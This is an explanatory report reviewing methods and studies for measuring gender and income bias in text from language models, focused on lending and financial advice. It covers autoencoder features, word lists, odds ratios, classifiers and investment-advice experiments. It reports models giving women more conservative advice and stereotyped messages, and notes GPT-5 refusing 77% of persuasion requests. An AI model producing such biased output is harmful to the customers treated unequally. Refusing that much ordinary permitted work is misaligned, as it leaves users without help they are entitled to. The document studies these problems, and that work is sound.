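### Why features latch on to cue words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, suggest why autoencoders might favour topics over more complex ideas. Following earlier research, they compared each feature's activation on reasoning text and on other text, and took the 100 features with the largest differences as candidate reasoning features. Reasoning text often contains words such as "wait" and "therefore", so the candidates could include features that respond only to those words.

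Their mathematical model splits an activation into a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a remainder that varies with the phrasing. The cue lies in one direction, while the remainder is spread over many. In this simplified setting, the penalty in the loss removes any component smaller than a cutoff and shrinks the others. Suppose the cue and the remainder each have size 1, and the remainder is spread over 100 directions, so that a typical component of it has size 0.1. With a cutoff of 0.2, the penalty reduces the cue to 0.8, and Ma and colleagues' theorem implies that it leaves at most about 5% of the remainder's squared size on average.

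Prejudice against women in lending can take many forms, from a claim about default rates to a doubt about childcare, while words such as "female" and "mother" recur. By the same logic, an autoencoder should capture the words more readily than the prejudice. Ma and colleagues didn't test this case, but their experiments on reasoning fit the theory. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few of the words most associated with a feature into text that involved no reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate features. For the others, a language model wrote counterexamples, including paraphrases that kept the reasoning but didn't activate the feature. None of the features met the researchers' criteria for tracking reasoning itself.

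Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found similar shortcuts when they tested features as detectors on 113 classification tasks. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the five loan sentences would give a perfect 1. One feature appeared to separate AI-written text from human text, with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI-written texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop. Another feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, which fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French.

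Rewording within one language can also switch features off. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often an active feature stayed active after a paraphrase. For rare features, the rate fell from 65% to 58.5% as they enlarged the autoencoder and let more features be active at once, while for common features it stayed above 95%. Their main experiments used an older model, GPT-2, and autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features, so the percentages may not carry over to Gemma Scope. But a feature for prejudice against female borrowers would presumably be rare, and a filter that depended on it could miss a prejudiced remark after rewording.

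### Labels and simpler detectors

A feature's label can be convincing but wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature labelled as names of researchers and scientific authors was an excellent detector of text about Italy. Ahsan and Wallace found that a feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" often responded to heart-valve replacements in medical notes. The label had come from general text, where replacing car parts comes up more often than replacing heart valves, so Ahsan and Wallace wrote new labels from clinical notes before relying on them. Labels from general text could be just as misleading in credit files.

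*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared normal autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed or restricted at random values, so those parts could learn little or nothing. On a standard test of how well people or models can interpret the features, the partly random versions scored 0.87 and the normal ones 0.90. Features that look meaningful are therefore weak evidence that training has found the model's own concepts. In a separate test on artificial data with known features, three of four designs, including the JumpReLU design that Gemma Scope uses, recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all among the most frequent.

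Some of the pessimism may come from examining features one at a time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that a concept can spread over a group of features that make sense only in combination. The bias ratio uses a group of features, but it adds them together as if each were separate evidence of bias.

Lenders could also use a linear probe, a simpler classifier that learns one weight for each number in the original activations, without an autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent improvement over probes and other standard classifiers when they added autoencoder features to the available methods. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found that linear probes were better at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar user prompts, and gave basic autoencoder research a lower priority as a result. In lending,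 Tripathy and Buckmann could not trace their models' internal differences by race to particular autoencoder features. However, a probe needs labelled examples, and if every biased example mentions women and no neutral example does, it will learn the same shortcut of detecting mentions of women instead of bias.

### Sentence pairs that would settle the question

Small changes to the five sentences would show whether the ratio depends on their topic or their prejudice. Tatsat and Shater report no such tests. The table lists four possible changes and the result each explanation predicts.

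| Changed sentence | Original score | If the ratio follows the topic | If it follows the prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Applicant is a woman with a stable job and good credit score, approval recommended." | 0.283 | Rises | Stays about the same |
| "Application assessed based on income and debt-to-income ratio; sex was not considered." | 0.250 | Rises | Stays about the same |
| "Male applicants in this age group are as responsible with repayments as females." | 0.395 | Stays about the same | Falls |
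| "Applicant is a single father with irregular income, so high-risk loan." | 0.405 | Stays about the same | Falls, if the prejudice concerns women |

The sentence about equally responsible men and women is probably the most informative, because it keeps the words for both sexes and removes only the claim that one is worse. The sentence stating that sex was not considered matters most in practice, because compliance staff often write such statements and a filter that flagged them would send the most carefully prepared files to review.

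The result for the single-father version is harder to interpret. If the score stays at about 0.405, the ratio may be responding to family words in general, or it may be detecting a prejudice against single parents of either sex. If the score falls, the features may simply respond more strongly to "mother" than to "father". A further version, "Applicant has irregular income, so high-risk loan", would help because it doesn't mention family. If its score stayed high, that would suggest the irregular income or the adverse judgement was the cause.

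One pair of each kind wouldn't be enough, since features can switch off after a harmless paraphrase. A tester would need to try many wordings of each pair, along with some changes that shouldn't affect the ratio, such as replacing "stable job" with "steady job". If these changes move the ratio as much as adding "woman" does, the tester has measured the ratio's sensitivity to wording. The tester should also fix the list of features and the threshold before the test, using sentences that aren't in it.

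All of these changes check whether the filter reacts to harmless mentions of sex. Ms Keller's case can test the opposite problem, whether the filter misses a suspect remark that contains no word for a woman or a mother. The model wrote that her "family commitments make a return to full earnings uncertain". A tester could score this alongside "The applicant's seasonal contracts make a return to full earnings uncertain", which raises the same doubt for a business reason. If the two scored alike, the ratio would have missed the part of the recommendation that most needed review.

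## How do word lists and word ratios measure gender bias in text?

Word lists and word ratios measure gender bias by counting words, so they require only the finished text, not access to the model's activations. A word list, or lexicon, can score a single text, while a word ratio compares two sets of texts. Most of the research behind these methods concerns reference letters, biographies and job applications. It covers gender and occasionally race, but hardly ever income.

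### Scoring a single text

The simplest lexicon score is the share of a text's words that are on the list:

share = listed words ÷ all words

A 200-word letter with six listed words scores 0.03. If the lender adds a 100-word legal notice, the score drops to 0.02, even though the rest of the letter is unchanged. The count also ignores grammar, so "supportive" and "not supportive" add the same amount.

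Some lexicons give each word a weight, such as a negative number for words that people associate with women and a positive one for words they associate with men. Lin and Li give this formula for combining the weights:

score = Σ sgn(w)w² ÷ Σ|w|

Here w is a word's weight, and sgn(w) is 1 if the weight is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose a text contains three listed words with weights of 0.2, −0.6 and 0.1. The signed squares are 0.04, −0.36 and 0.01, which add up to −0.31. The weights without their signs add up to 0.9, so the score is −0.31 divided by 0.9, or about −0.34. This is further from zero than the plain mean of the three weights, −0.1, because squaring gives the strongest word more influence.

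Dhamala, Sun and colleagues (2021) introduced the formula in *BOLD*, a set of prompts and measures for testing text generators. They observed that most words in any text are nearly neutral and pull a plain average towards zero. In a text with 100 words scored 0.05 and one word scored −0.6, the plain mean is 0.04, slightly masculine, while the weighted score is −0.02, slightly feminine.

The weighted score doesn't measure how much loaded language a text contains, which is a drawback for an auditor. If every other word has a weight of zero, a letter with one word weighted −0.6 scores −0.6, and so does a letter with twenty such words. An auditor should therefore report the number of listed words in the text next to the score.

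Gender polarity measures whether a text leans towards male or female language. Dhamala and colleagues proposed two versions. The first counts words that are specific to one gender, such as "he" or "she". The second uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. The line between "she" and "he" gives a gender direction, g, and the polarity of a word with embedding v is the cosine of the angle between the two:

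b = (v · g) ÷ (‖v‖ ‖g‖)

The result lies between −1 and 1. To score a whole text, the researchers either combined the word scores with the squared weighting or took the score of the most strongly gendered word. They used an embedding with much of the gender stereotyping removed, so that profession names would not count as male or female. They set the cutoffs between male, female and neutral by testing the score on a few texts whose gender they knew.

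If a text is scored by its most polar word, a single "she" can determine the score of a whole letter. Gender polarity can show whether a model assumes that the owner of a building firm is a man. It is a poor measure of how the text treats the person, since a respectful letter about Ms Keller and an insulting one could have the same polarity.

### The odds ratio and its trouble with rare words

An odds ratio needs two sets of texts but no lexicon. For any word, it is

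OR = [a ÷ (A − a)] ÷ [b ÷ (B − b)]

where a is the number of times the word appears in texts about men, A is the total number of words in those texts, and b and B are the same figures for women. If a word appears 60 times in 10,000 words about men and 30 times in 10,000 words about women, the odds are 60 to 9,940 and 30 to 9,970, and the ratio is about 2.0. A value above 1 means that the word is more typical of texts about men. A word twice as common in texts about women would score about 0.5, so researchers often take the logarithm, which puts the two cases at equal distances from zero.

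The same ratio can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Counts of 60 and 30 give a ratio of 2.0, with a usual 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3.1. Counts of 6 and 3 in texts of the same length give the same ratio, but the interval is 0.5 to 8, which includes a strong lean towards women. Both intervals are too narrow for real letters because they treat every word as an independent draw, while a single letter may use "supportive" five times.

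Zero counts cause a worse problem. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) reports word counts from short messages that Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, wrote to female and male recipients. "Bro" appeared seven times in messages to men and never in messages to women, so its odds ratio is infinite. A word that appeared only once in messages to men and never in messages to women would also have an infinite ratio and tie with "bro" at the top of the ranking.

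Smoothing solves this by adding a small constant to every count. The table shows its effect on three of the published counts and on an invented word that appears only once. The table assumes the two sets of messages are about equally long.

| Word | Messages to men | Messages to women | Odds ratio | After adding 0.5 | After adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bro" | 7 | 0 | Infinite | 15 | 8 |
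| Invented word | 1 | 0 | Infinite | 3 | 2 |
| "support" | 15 | 23 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| "empower" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Smoothing separates "bro" from the one-off word and barely changes the ratio for "support". But the size of a rare word's ratio depends heavily on the smoothing constant, which the analyst chooses. Smoothing also adds no evidence. The 95% interval for the "support" ratio runs from about 0.3 to 1.3, so the difference could easily be chance, even though it may look like a stereotype.

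Pauli and colleagues ranked words by the difference between their counts in messages to men and in messages to women, which avoids dividing by zero but favours common words. "Great" ranked above "bro" because it appeared 64 times in messages to men and 49 times in messages to women, a difference of 15.

Ranking words this way also involves many comparisons. If an auditor tests 2,000 words and there is no real difference between the groups, about 100 words will still appear statistically significant at the usual 5% level. One remedy is to choose a few categories of words in advance and calculate one odds ratio for each. This gives larger counts and fewer chances of a false positive, but the auditor again needs a lexicon.

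### Measuring which words a model prefers

Two other ratios measure a model's preferences between words directly. The co-occurrence ratio, as Lin and Li describe it, uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. For one prompt, it is

R = P(female words) ÷ [P(female words) + P(male words)]

and the final score is the average over many prompts. Suppose a model continues "The owner of the bakery said that" with "she" 6% of the time and "he" 3% of the time. The ratio is 0.67. It would also be 0.67 with probabilities of 0.6% and 0.3%, although the model would then hardly ever use either word.

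Averaging the ratio across trades can hide opposite stereotypes. If the ratio is 0.9 for owners of childcare businesses and 0.1 for owners of building firms, the average is 0.5, the same as for a model that scores 0.5 on both. An auditor would have to look at the ratio for each trade to see the difference.

The bias-pair ratio, from Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GenderCARE*, has nothing to do with the bias ratio that Tatsat and Shater read from a model's activations. Tang and colleagues asked models to write a text about a given gender using one of two descriptions, such as "silly" or "intelligent" for a woman. The score is

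bias-pair ratio = biased descriptions chosen ÷ all descriptions chosen

The study used about 104,000 prompts and varied the order of the two options. A model that chose at random would have a ratio of 0.5. Across 14 open models, the ratio ranged from 0.39 to 0.56 for men and from 0.42 to 0.57 for women. The 13-billion-parameter version of StableBeluga had the largest gap, with 0.39 for men and 0.53 for women.

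That gap is hard to interpret because the word pairs for men differed from those for women. In one example, the insult for a man was an obscenity, which a model may avoid more readily than "silly" regardless of the person's gender. The biased descriptions also included occupations dominated by one gender, so choosing a stereotypical job counts as much as choosing an insult. The model must also pick one of the two words, even if it would have used neither in its own writing.

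### What classifiers add

A trained classifier estimates a property of a whole sentence or text instead of looking up its words. Sentiment scores indicate whether the language is positive or negative. VADER, a common sentiment tool designed for social media, uses rules rather than a trained classifier and rates each text from −1 to 1. Google's Perspective API estimates the probability that a text is toxic.

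Regard is the attitude that a text conveys towards a person or group, which can differ from the sentiment of its words. "She was delighted that her neighbours paid her rent again" is cheerful but portrays her as dependent. To build the first regard classifier, researchers had a language model complete phrases such as "The woman worked as" and asked people to label the results.

Agency classifiers, which researchers developed for reference letters and similar documents, distinguish agentic from communal language. Agentic language presents someone as leading, deciding or achieving. Communal language presents someone as helping, caring or getting along with others. Both can be complimentary, so sentiment scores often don't distinguish them.

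To compare the groups, researchers score every document and test the difference between the averages:

t = (mean for men − mean for women) ÷ √(s²ₘ/nₘ + s²_f/n_f)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores in each group and n is the number of documents. Because the terms in the denominator of t are divided by n, t grows as researchers add documents, even if the difference between men and women stays the same. A large t therefore shows that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that it is large.

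### Reference letters and biographies

The letters about Kelly and Joseph come from *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023), which applied most of these methods to an early version of ChatGPT. In the first experiment, the researchers requested 120 letters, varying the age and occupation but always using those two names. That was too little text to compare single words, so they pooled words into nine categories. The odds ratio was 1.18 for agentic words and 1.25 for words they classed as masculine, both more common in Joseph's letters. It was 0.91 for communal words and 0.84 for words about personal life, such as "home" and "family", both more common in Kelly's. For professional words it was 1.00.

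These differences are modest, and Wan and colleagues give no margins of error for them. Because they used one name for each gender, they also can't separate the effect of gender from whatever else a model associates with "Kelly" or "Joseph".

The second experiment was much larger and closer to real use. Wan and colleagues changed the names and pronouns in Wikipedia biographies to make male and female versions, then asked ChatGPT to write a letter based on each. It wrote 6,028 letters, half of them about men. Letters about men had a higher proportion of agentic sentences (t = 10.47). If the scores were equally spread in both groups, the letters about men scored about 0.27 standard deviations higher, a real but fairly small difference. They were also more positive (t = 5.93), while the difference in formality was weak (t = 1.48).

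The ranking of single words was less convincing. ChatGPT's ten most male-associated adjectives included "reputable" but also "kind", which is on the study's list of communal words. The ten most female-associated ones included "warm" and "emotional", but also "weekly" and "multi". For Alpaca, a second model in the study, "orange" was among the top ten for men. Ranking by odds ratio often produces odd results like these because a few occurrences can put a rare word near the top.

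Wan and colleagues also examined invented sentences, meaning those that didn't follow from the biography. They identified these with a model trained to detect whether one text follows from another. In ChatGPT's letters about women, the invented sentences were significantly less agentic than the letters as a whole. In its letters about men, the invented sentences were more formal and more positive.

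In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) built a benchmark for language agency with 5,400 prompts for biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters. They trained a new classifier on sentences that ChatGPT rewrote in agentic and communal versions and two people then checked. On 373 test sentences, its accuracy was 91.69%, compared with 66.49% for the classifier from the 2023 study, 52.28% for sentiment analysis and 46.65% for matching words against agentic and communal lists. The 2023 classifier's lower accuracy somewhat weakens that study's findings about agency.

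Word matching was 46.65% accurate, exactly the accuracy of a program that labels every sentence communal, since 174 of the 373 test sentences were communal. Such a program would also match the other performance figures that Wan and Chang report for word matching. The lists probably matched few of the sentences, with "communal" as the default label. Labelling every sentence agentic would have been 53.35% accurate, slightly better than sentiment analysis.

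For each group of people, the benchmark subtracts the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones. In a sample of human-written biographies, 68.87% of sentences about men were agentic and 31.13% communal, a gap of 37.73 points after rounding. For women the gap was 27.61 points. The two gaps differ by 10.12 points, but the share of agentic sentences differs by only about five. This is because every sentence is classed as either agentic or communal, so one that changes category raises one percentage and lowers the other by the same amount.

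The final bias score is the variance of these gaps across groups. Averaged over the three kinds of text, the gender score was 34.62 for ChatGPT, 50.11 for Llama 3 and 51.99 for Mistral. Variance squares the differences, so doubling the gap between men and women quadruples the score. The score is also the same whether a model favours men or women by a given amount, so it can't show whether an attempt to reduce bias has reversed it. When Wan and Chang told ChatGPT to avoid bias, its reviews of White professors went from favouring men by 5.56 points to favouring women by 16.84.

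The evidence is mixed for Wan and Chang's conclusion that language models are more gender-biased than human writers. For biographies, only Mistral, at 10.87 points, exceeded the human figure of 10.12, while ChatGPT and Llama 3 were both around 8.5. For reviews of professors, all three models showed clearly larger gaps than humans. Wan and Chang had no human-written reference letters, so they compared the models with the machine-written letters from 2023 instead. The benchmark also covers race, and all three models tended to describe Black women in less agentic terms than most other groups.

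### Job applications

Ding, Hu and colleagues, in *Probing Social Bias in Labor Market Text Generation by ChatGPT*, tried to make word lists sensitive to context. They started with inventories that social scientists had compiled and validated for research on employment. Their method hides one word of a text at a time and asks a separate language model to predict it. It then takes the feminine and masculine words from the inventory, keeps those the model considers most likely in that position, and ranks them, with rank 1 for the likeliest. The score for the position is

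S = mean rank of feminine words − mean rank of masculine words

If two masculine words rank first and second and two feminine words rank third and fourth, S is 3.5 − 1.5 = 2, so the context leans masculine. The score for the text is the average of S over all positions.

This approach can detect gendered phrasing even if the text contains no listed words. But it hides each word before scoring that word's position, so replacing "seasonal" with "irregular" doesn't change the score for that position. The replacement changes the total only through the predictions for the surrounding words.

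Six experts in sociology and management labelled a sample of job adverts for gender bias, and the scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with their labels. This strongly supports using the method on job adverts. In another test, the method distinguished biographies of men from biographies of women with an AUC of 0.97. The inventory for that test consisted of words such as "he" and "she", so the result shows that the method can identify whether a text is about a man or a woman, but not whether it treats them unfairly.

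Ding and colleagues then gave more than 33,000 job adverts from LinkedIn to GPT-3.5 Turbo and had it write an application for each. They scored the adverts and the applications with four inventories:

| Inventory | Correlation between advert and application | Average shift | Distance from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological traits, such as "caring" or "confident" | 0.644 | More masculine | Smaller |
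| Job roles, such as social skills or work under pressure | 0.708 | Less masculine | Smaller |
| Work and family, such as parental leave or weekend work | 0.451 | More masculine | Larger |
| Explicit gender words, such as "she" or "man" | 0.777 | More masculine | Larger |

They describe the results as showing that ChatGPT amplifies bias, but the distance from neutral grew for only two of the four inventories. In all four, the applications varied less than the adverts. Each advert produced a single application, so the experiment doesn't compare male and female applicants. It measures how masculine or feminine the language is, not whether a model treats women worse.

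### Persuasive messages from 13 models

The study by Pauli and colleagues is the most recent of these and covers newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. It used 150 requests for personal messages and 150 for political arguments, each in a female and a male version. One request was for a message asking "my female coworker" or "my male coworker" to swap lunch shifts. Thirteen models wrote a reply of two or three sentences to each version.

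Pauli and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, compare the two replies in 19 categories, such as emotional appeal, politeness and directness, instead of counting words. For each category, GPT-4o gave a score from −3 to 3, depending on which reply had more of that quality. It scored every pair twice, with the replies in opposite orders, and the researchers averaged the two scores after reversing the sign of the second. They then averaged over all pairs and tested whether the differences were consistently in one direction.

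All 13 models showed stereotypical differences. Messages to women tended to be more affectionate, polite, emotional and focused on relationships, while messages to men tended to be more direct, logical and focused on getting something done. The political arguments followed the same pattern in ten models. Pauli and colleagues left out the other three because those models refused too often. GPT-5, for example, refused 77% of the requests. GPT-5 mini showed similar differences in 15 other languages.

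To compare models, the study adds up the sizes of the 19 average differences. Several categories overlap, including "affectionate", "communal" and "relational", so one warm phrase can add to the total several times. Small random differences also increase the total, because the sum ignores their direction.

The judge's results might only have reflected words such as "woman", which appeared 248 times in Llama 3.3's arguments for women and three times in those for men. Pauli and colleagues replaced all such words with neutral ones and repeated the comparison. The pattern across the 19 categories hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.987 for arguments and 0.991 for messages. A second judge model produced a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.814 and 0.852.

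Human readers confirmed the overall trend. When asked which of two texts was warmer or more caring, they chose the one for women significantly more often, and when asked which was more practical or direct, they more often chose the one for men. But they often disagreed about individual pairs, with agreement as low as 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method can therefore show that a model writes differently to women over hundreds of messages, but a compliance officer couldn't rely on it to judge one email.

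The instructions may have exaggerated the differences. They described the model as a skilled rhetorician who knows how to persuade different target groups, and the requests for arguments named a female or male audience, so a model that tailored its message was to some extent doing what the user wanted. The differences are still informative. When arguing against a carbon tax, Llama 3.3 wrote to women about "making ends meet for your family" and to men about jobs in male-dominated industries.

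### What carries over to loan text

Wan and colleagues' word lists for reference letters work poorly on lending text. They class "sufficien*" (the asterisk stands for any ending) as masculine, "trust" as feminine, "assist" as communal, "home" as personal, "business" as professional and "capacity" as a sign of ability. In lending, these are technical terms. An ordinary sentence such as "The business has sufficient capacity to repay, and the loan includes a deed of trust on the home" contains five listed words out of 18, and none of them describes the borrower's character. If the software also counts words that begin with a listed term, it classes "public assistance" as communal language.

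In a comparison of matched applications, technical terms on the word list should appear about equally often for men and women, so they wouldn't usually create a false difference. But they can hide a real one. Suppose a model uses communal words 40 times to describe women and 20 times to describe men in texts of the same length, a ratio of two to one. If technical terms add 400 matches to each side, the totals are 440 and 420, and the ratio falls to 1.05.

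The contrast between agentic and communal language also fits loan files less well than it fits reference letters. A credit memo assesses whether income is stable and whether a business will last, and it seldom praises leadership or kindness. A sentence such as "The debt-to-income ratio is 43%" is neither agentic nor communal, but Wan and Chang's classifier would have to label it as one or the other because they trained it on only those two categories.

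The odds ratio is easier to transfer to lending because it needs no list from another field. An auditor could have a model write memos for many pairs of applicants like Maria and Martin Keller and see which words differ. It would be worth choosing some words in advance that cast doubt on an applicant's income, such as "irregular", "unstable" and "uncertain". The auditor should count the memos that contain each word, not its total uses, so that one repetitive memo can't produce the result. A version of the bias-pair test could offer the model "irregular" and "seasonal" as descriptions of the same income and record which it picks for each applicant. It should offer the same two words for men and women, unlike Tang and colleagues' test.

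Two methods from the studies of letters and job applications suit lending particularly well. Ding and colleagues compared job adverts with applications. Lenders could similarly score the loan file as well as the memo, since a model may simply repeat gendered language that an officer put in the file. Wan and colleagues' check for invented material would catch more in Ms Keller's case. Her file gave a date for her return to full work, so a good check should mark the model's doubt about her return as unsupported, whether or not a word list includes "family" or "commitments".

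The persuasion study is most relevant to marketing. Only nine of its 150 message requests concerned money, and those were requests to friends, relatives or colleagues, not offers from a bank. But a lender that asks a model for one email to female customers and another to male customers gives it much the same kind of instruction. If the women's email emphasised family budgets and the men's emphasised investment, both could be polite and accurate, and the lender would have to compare many pairs to notice the pattern.

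## What do word-list studies of generated financial text find about gender and income?

Word-list studies find some gender differences in the marketing and financial advice that language models write, but they give little reliable evidence about income. One study scored marketing slogans by gender and income and reported large gaps, but its published figures contradict one another. Studies of investment advice give more reliable evidence about gender, though many measure the recommended portfolio rather than the wording.

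### 1,700 slogans for a savings product

In *Towards Equitable AI*, Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025) had ChatGPT write about 100 slogans for each of 17 target groups. Sixteen groups had a stated gender, age, marital status, income or education, such as "a female individual", and the other was any individual. The slogans advertised a savings product, so the study concerns marketing and involved no loan applications or decisions.

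The researchers then counted words from four lists. The empowerment list has 34 terms, such as "confident" and "thrive", and the financial list has 31, such as "interest rate" and "dividends". The third list covers benefits and features ("cashback", "mobile app"), and the fourth covers personalization ("tailored", "luxury").

"Growth" is on both the empowerment and personalization lists, so a slogan about the growth of your savings scores on both. The financial list includes "auto loans" and "balance transfer", which an advert for savings would rarely mention. The personalization list includes "single parents" and "high-income", so a slogan can score on personalization just by naming the group in the prompt.

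Each group receives a score for each list, which Yilmaz and Ashqar call its relative bias:

relative bias = 100 × c ÷ (D × T)

Here c is the number of listed words in the group's slogans, D is the number of terms on the list, and T is the number of matches for that list across all groups. Suppose the empowerment list matches 200 words in the women's slogans, 50 in the men's and 1,000 overall. The women's slogans then score 0.59% and the men's 0.15%. The ratio is four to one, as it was for the raw counts, because D and T are the same for both groups. The formula doesn't adjust for length, so a group with longer slogans would tend to score higher on every list.

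Scores from different lists are not comparable. Slogans for women score 14.0% for empowerment and 5.71% for financial terms, but they could still contain more financial words than empowerment words, because the formula divides by how common each list's words are overall.

These are the published scores for men and women and for the three income bands:

| Word list | Men | Women | $10,000–60,000 | $100,000–150,000 | $250,000+ |
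|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 3.5% | 14.0% | 4.08% | 2.04% | 0.68% |
| Financial | 1.43% | 5.71% | 7.68% | 3.84% | 1.28% |
| Benefits and features | 1.48% | 5.92% | 3.24% | 1.62% | 0.54% |
| Personalization | 1.01% | 4.02% | 7.2% | 3.6% | 1.2% |

Yilmaz and Ashqar conclude that the slogans emphasise empowerment more for women, which could reinforce a stereotype about who needs it. They also conclude from these scores that financial messages mainly target the lowest income band, which they call "middle-income individuals".

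### Why the table can't be right

Yilmaz and Ashqar must have calculated these scores in some other way, because the printed formula could not have produced them. If a group's slogans contained every empowerment word in the study, c would equal T and the group would score 100 ÷ 34, or 2.94%, but women score 14.0%. The maximum for the financial list is 3.23%, but the lowest income band scores 7.68%.

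Even more strangely, the ratios between groups barely change across the four lists. On every list, women score about four times as high as men, non-binary people score the same as men, the income bands stand at exactly 6:3:1, and the three age groups stand at 5:3:2. Marital status and education follow similar but less exact patterns.

The four published ratios of women's scores to men's all lie between 3.98 and 4.00, but lists meant to capture different themes shouldn't agree so closely. If the model stressed empowerment for women and interest rates for men, women would score higher on one list and men on the other. Longer slogans for women could raise all four of their scores, but only by roughly the same factor. Even if the true ratio were four to one, with 200 matches for women and 50 for men, chance would usually put the measured ratio between about 2.9 and 5.5.

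The scores in the table look like a fixed share for each group multiplied by a total for each list. For empowerment and income, the three published scores are exactly 60%, 30% and 10% of 6.8. The paper doesn't explain this pattern, but whatever its cause, the four columns contain little more information about gender or income than one column would.

Yilmaz and Ashqar also plotted how the words were distributed across slogans, but their description of these plots contradicts the table. They report that financial words appeared more often in men's slogans than in women's, and more often for people with higher incomes than for those with lower incomes. The table shows the opposite in both cases, and it also reverses the gender difference for benefits and features. In their discussion, they follow the plots in warning that people on low incomes may miss out on financial information, although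 that group has the highest financial score in the table.

Totals and distributions can disagree if a few slogans contain many listed words, but slogans are short, so this is unlikely to explain a fourfold or sixfold reversal. Yilmaz and Ashqar may instead have misread some of the plots. Each curve shows the share of slogans with at most a given number of listed words, so a curve that climbs steeply at low numbers means the group received few of them. They describe younger people's curve for empowerment words as steeper and infer that younger people received more of them. That inference may be backwards, depending on where the curve is steep.

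They chose the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the curves. It uses the largest vertical gap between two of them:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of each group's slogans with at most x listed words. This D is unrelated to the list size above. With 100 slogans in each group, the gap must reach about 19 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. The discussion of results describes the curves but gives no test statistics or p-values. Comparing 16 groups with the "any individual" group on four lists takes 64 tests, and about three of them would look significant by chance.

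Both the table and the plots show more empowerment words in women's slogans than in men's. That direction is plausible and fits the warmer messages to women that Pauli and colleagues found, but the fourfold size of the difference is not usable. For financial words, the study doesn't establish whether men or women received more, or whether richer or poorer people did. Recounting the words in the original slogans would answer both questions.

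### When the prompt asks for a difference

Even a correct count would not settle whether these differences are bias. As with Pauli and colleagues' persuasive messages, the prompts specified a target group, so the user wanted some tailoring. Slogans for retirees, for example, can reasonably mention retirement.

On the other hand, the prompt specified the audience but not the content. A savings account pays women and men the same interest. If the generated text gives men the interest rate and encourages women to feel confident, it reflects an assumption about what women care about that was not in the prompt. A difference in facts, such as rates and fees, is harder to defend than a difference in tone, because customers need the facts to compare accounts.

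Differences by income are less clearly biased than differences by gender. A person earning $20,000 may reasonably want to hear about low fees and a person earning $300,000 about investments, just as a lender may lawfully consider income when it decides on a loan. The case for bias is stronger if the model leaves out something useful to both, such as the interest rate, when it writes for poorer customers, as if they couldn't understand it.

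The same difficulty arises outside finance. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) tested messages that three models wrote for specified groups, such as one encouraging men aged 25 to 44 in the American Midwest to adopt clean energy. The paper's list of masculine words includes "guy", "man" and "dude", so a message to men can score as masculine just because it uses one of these words to address its readers.

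Comparing two prompts would help separate the effect of the instruction from the model's own assumptions. One prompt could ask for a slogan "aimed at women", and the other could describe a customer who is a woman and ask for a slogan for a savings account. If the difference disappeared with the second prompt, the request for targeting would be the likely cause. A bank that used the first prompt would still send out the stereotype, but it could fix this by changing the prompt.

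### Advice that changes with one word

Studies of financial advice usually avoid this problem because the customer mentions being a man or a woman but doesn't ask for advice tailored to it. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a "Wo"*, gave 33 models from five companies prompts that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into equity funds, or $900 less on savings of $50,000. The gap appeared across companies and model generations. It shrank when the prompt contained more information about the investor, but it didn't disappear.

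*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) found a less uniform pattern in newer models. Researchers at Bond University gave GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 the same 1,000 investor profiles, five times each, and asked them to choose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in shares. Risk tolerance and investment length affected their choices most, and only Claude's choices depended on gender. The researchers treated income as a legitimate reason for different advice.

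These results are compatible with Foltyn and Olsson's because the Bond University profiles were detailed, and detail reduces the gap. The three portfolios were also 30 points apart, so a shift of 1.8 points would rarely change which one a model picked.

A third study, reported by Quartz (2026), tested seven chatbots on emergency savings, retirement withdrawals and investment portfolios. According to the University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, all seven gave generally sound advice, but Meta AI suggested safer portfolios with fewer stocks to women.

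None of these numbers comes from a word list. A word list would give the same score to an answer that recommends 60% in shares and one that recommends 58% if their wording were otherwise the same.

### Word counts against an AI judge

Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, shows how much the result can depend on the measure. The dataset contains 31,734 pieces of advice that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote for invented people in India. In its simplest part, 702 pairs of people differed only in gender. Mahajan checked each answer for keywords on 11 topics. These are the shares of answers with at least one keyword for seven of them:

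| Topic | Advice to women | Advice to men |
|---|---|---|
| Employment and income | 100% | 100% |
| Safe assets | 99.9% | 100% |
| Investment | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| Financial literacy | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Risky assets | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| Credit and debt | 28.8% | 20.5% |
| Family dependence | 12.8% | 8.5% |

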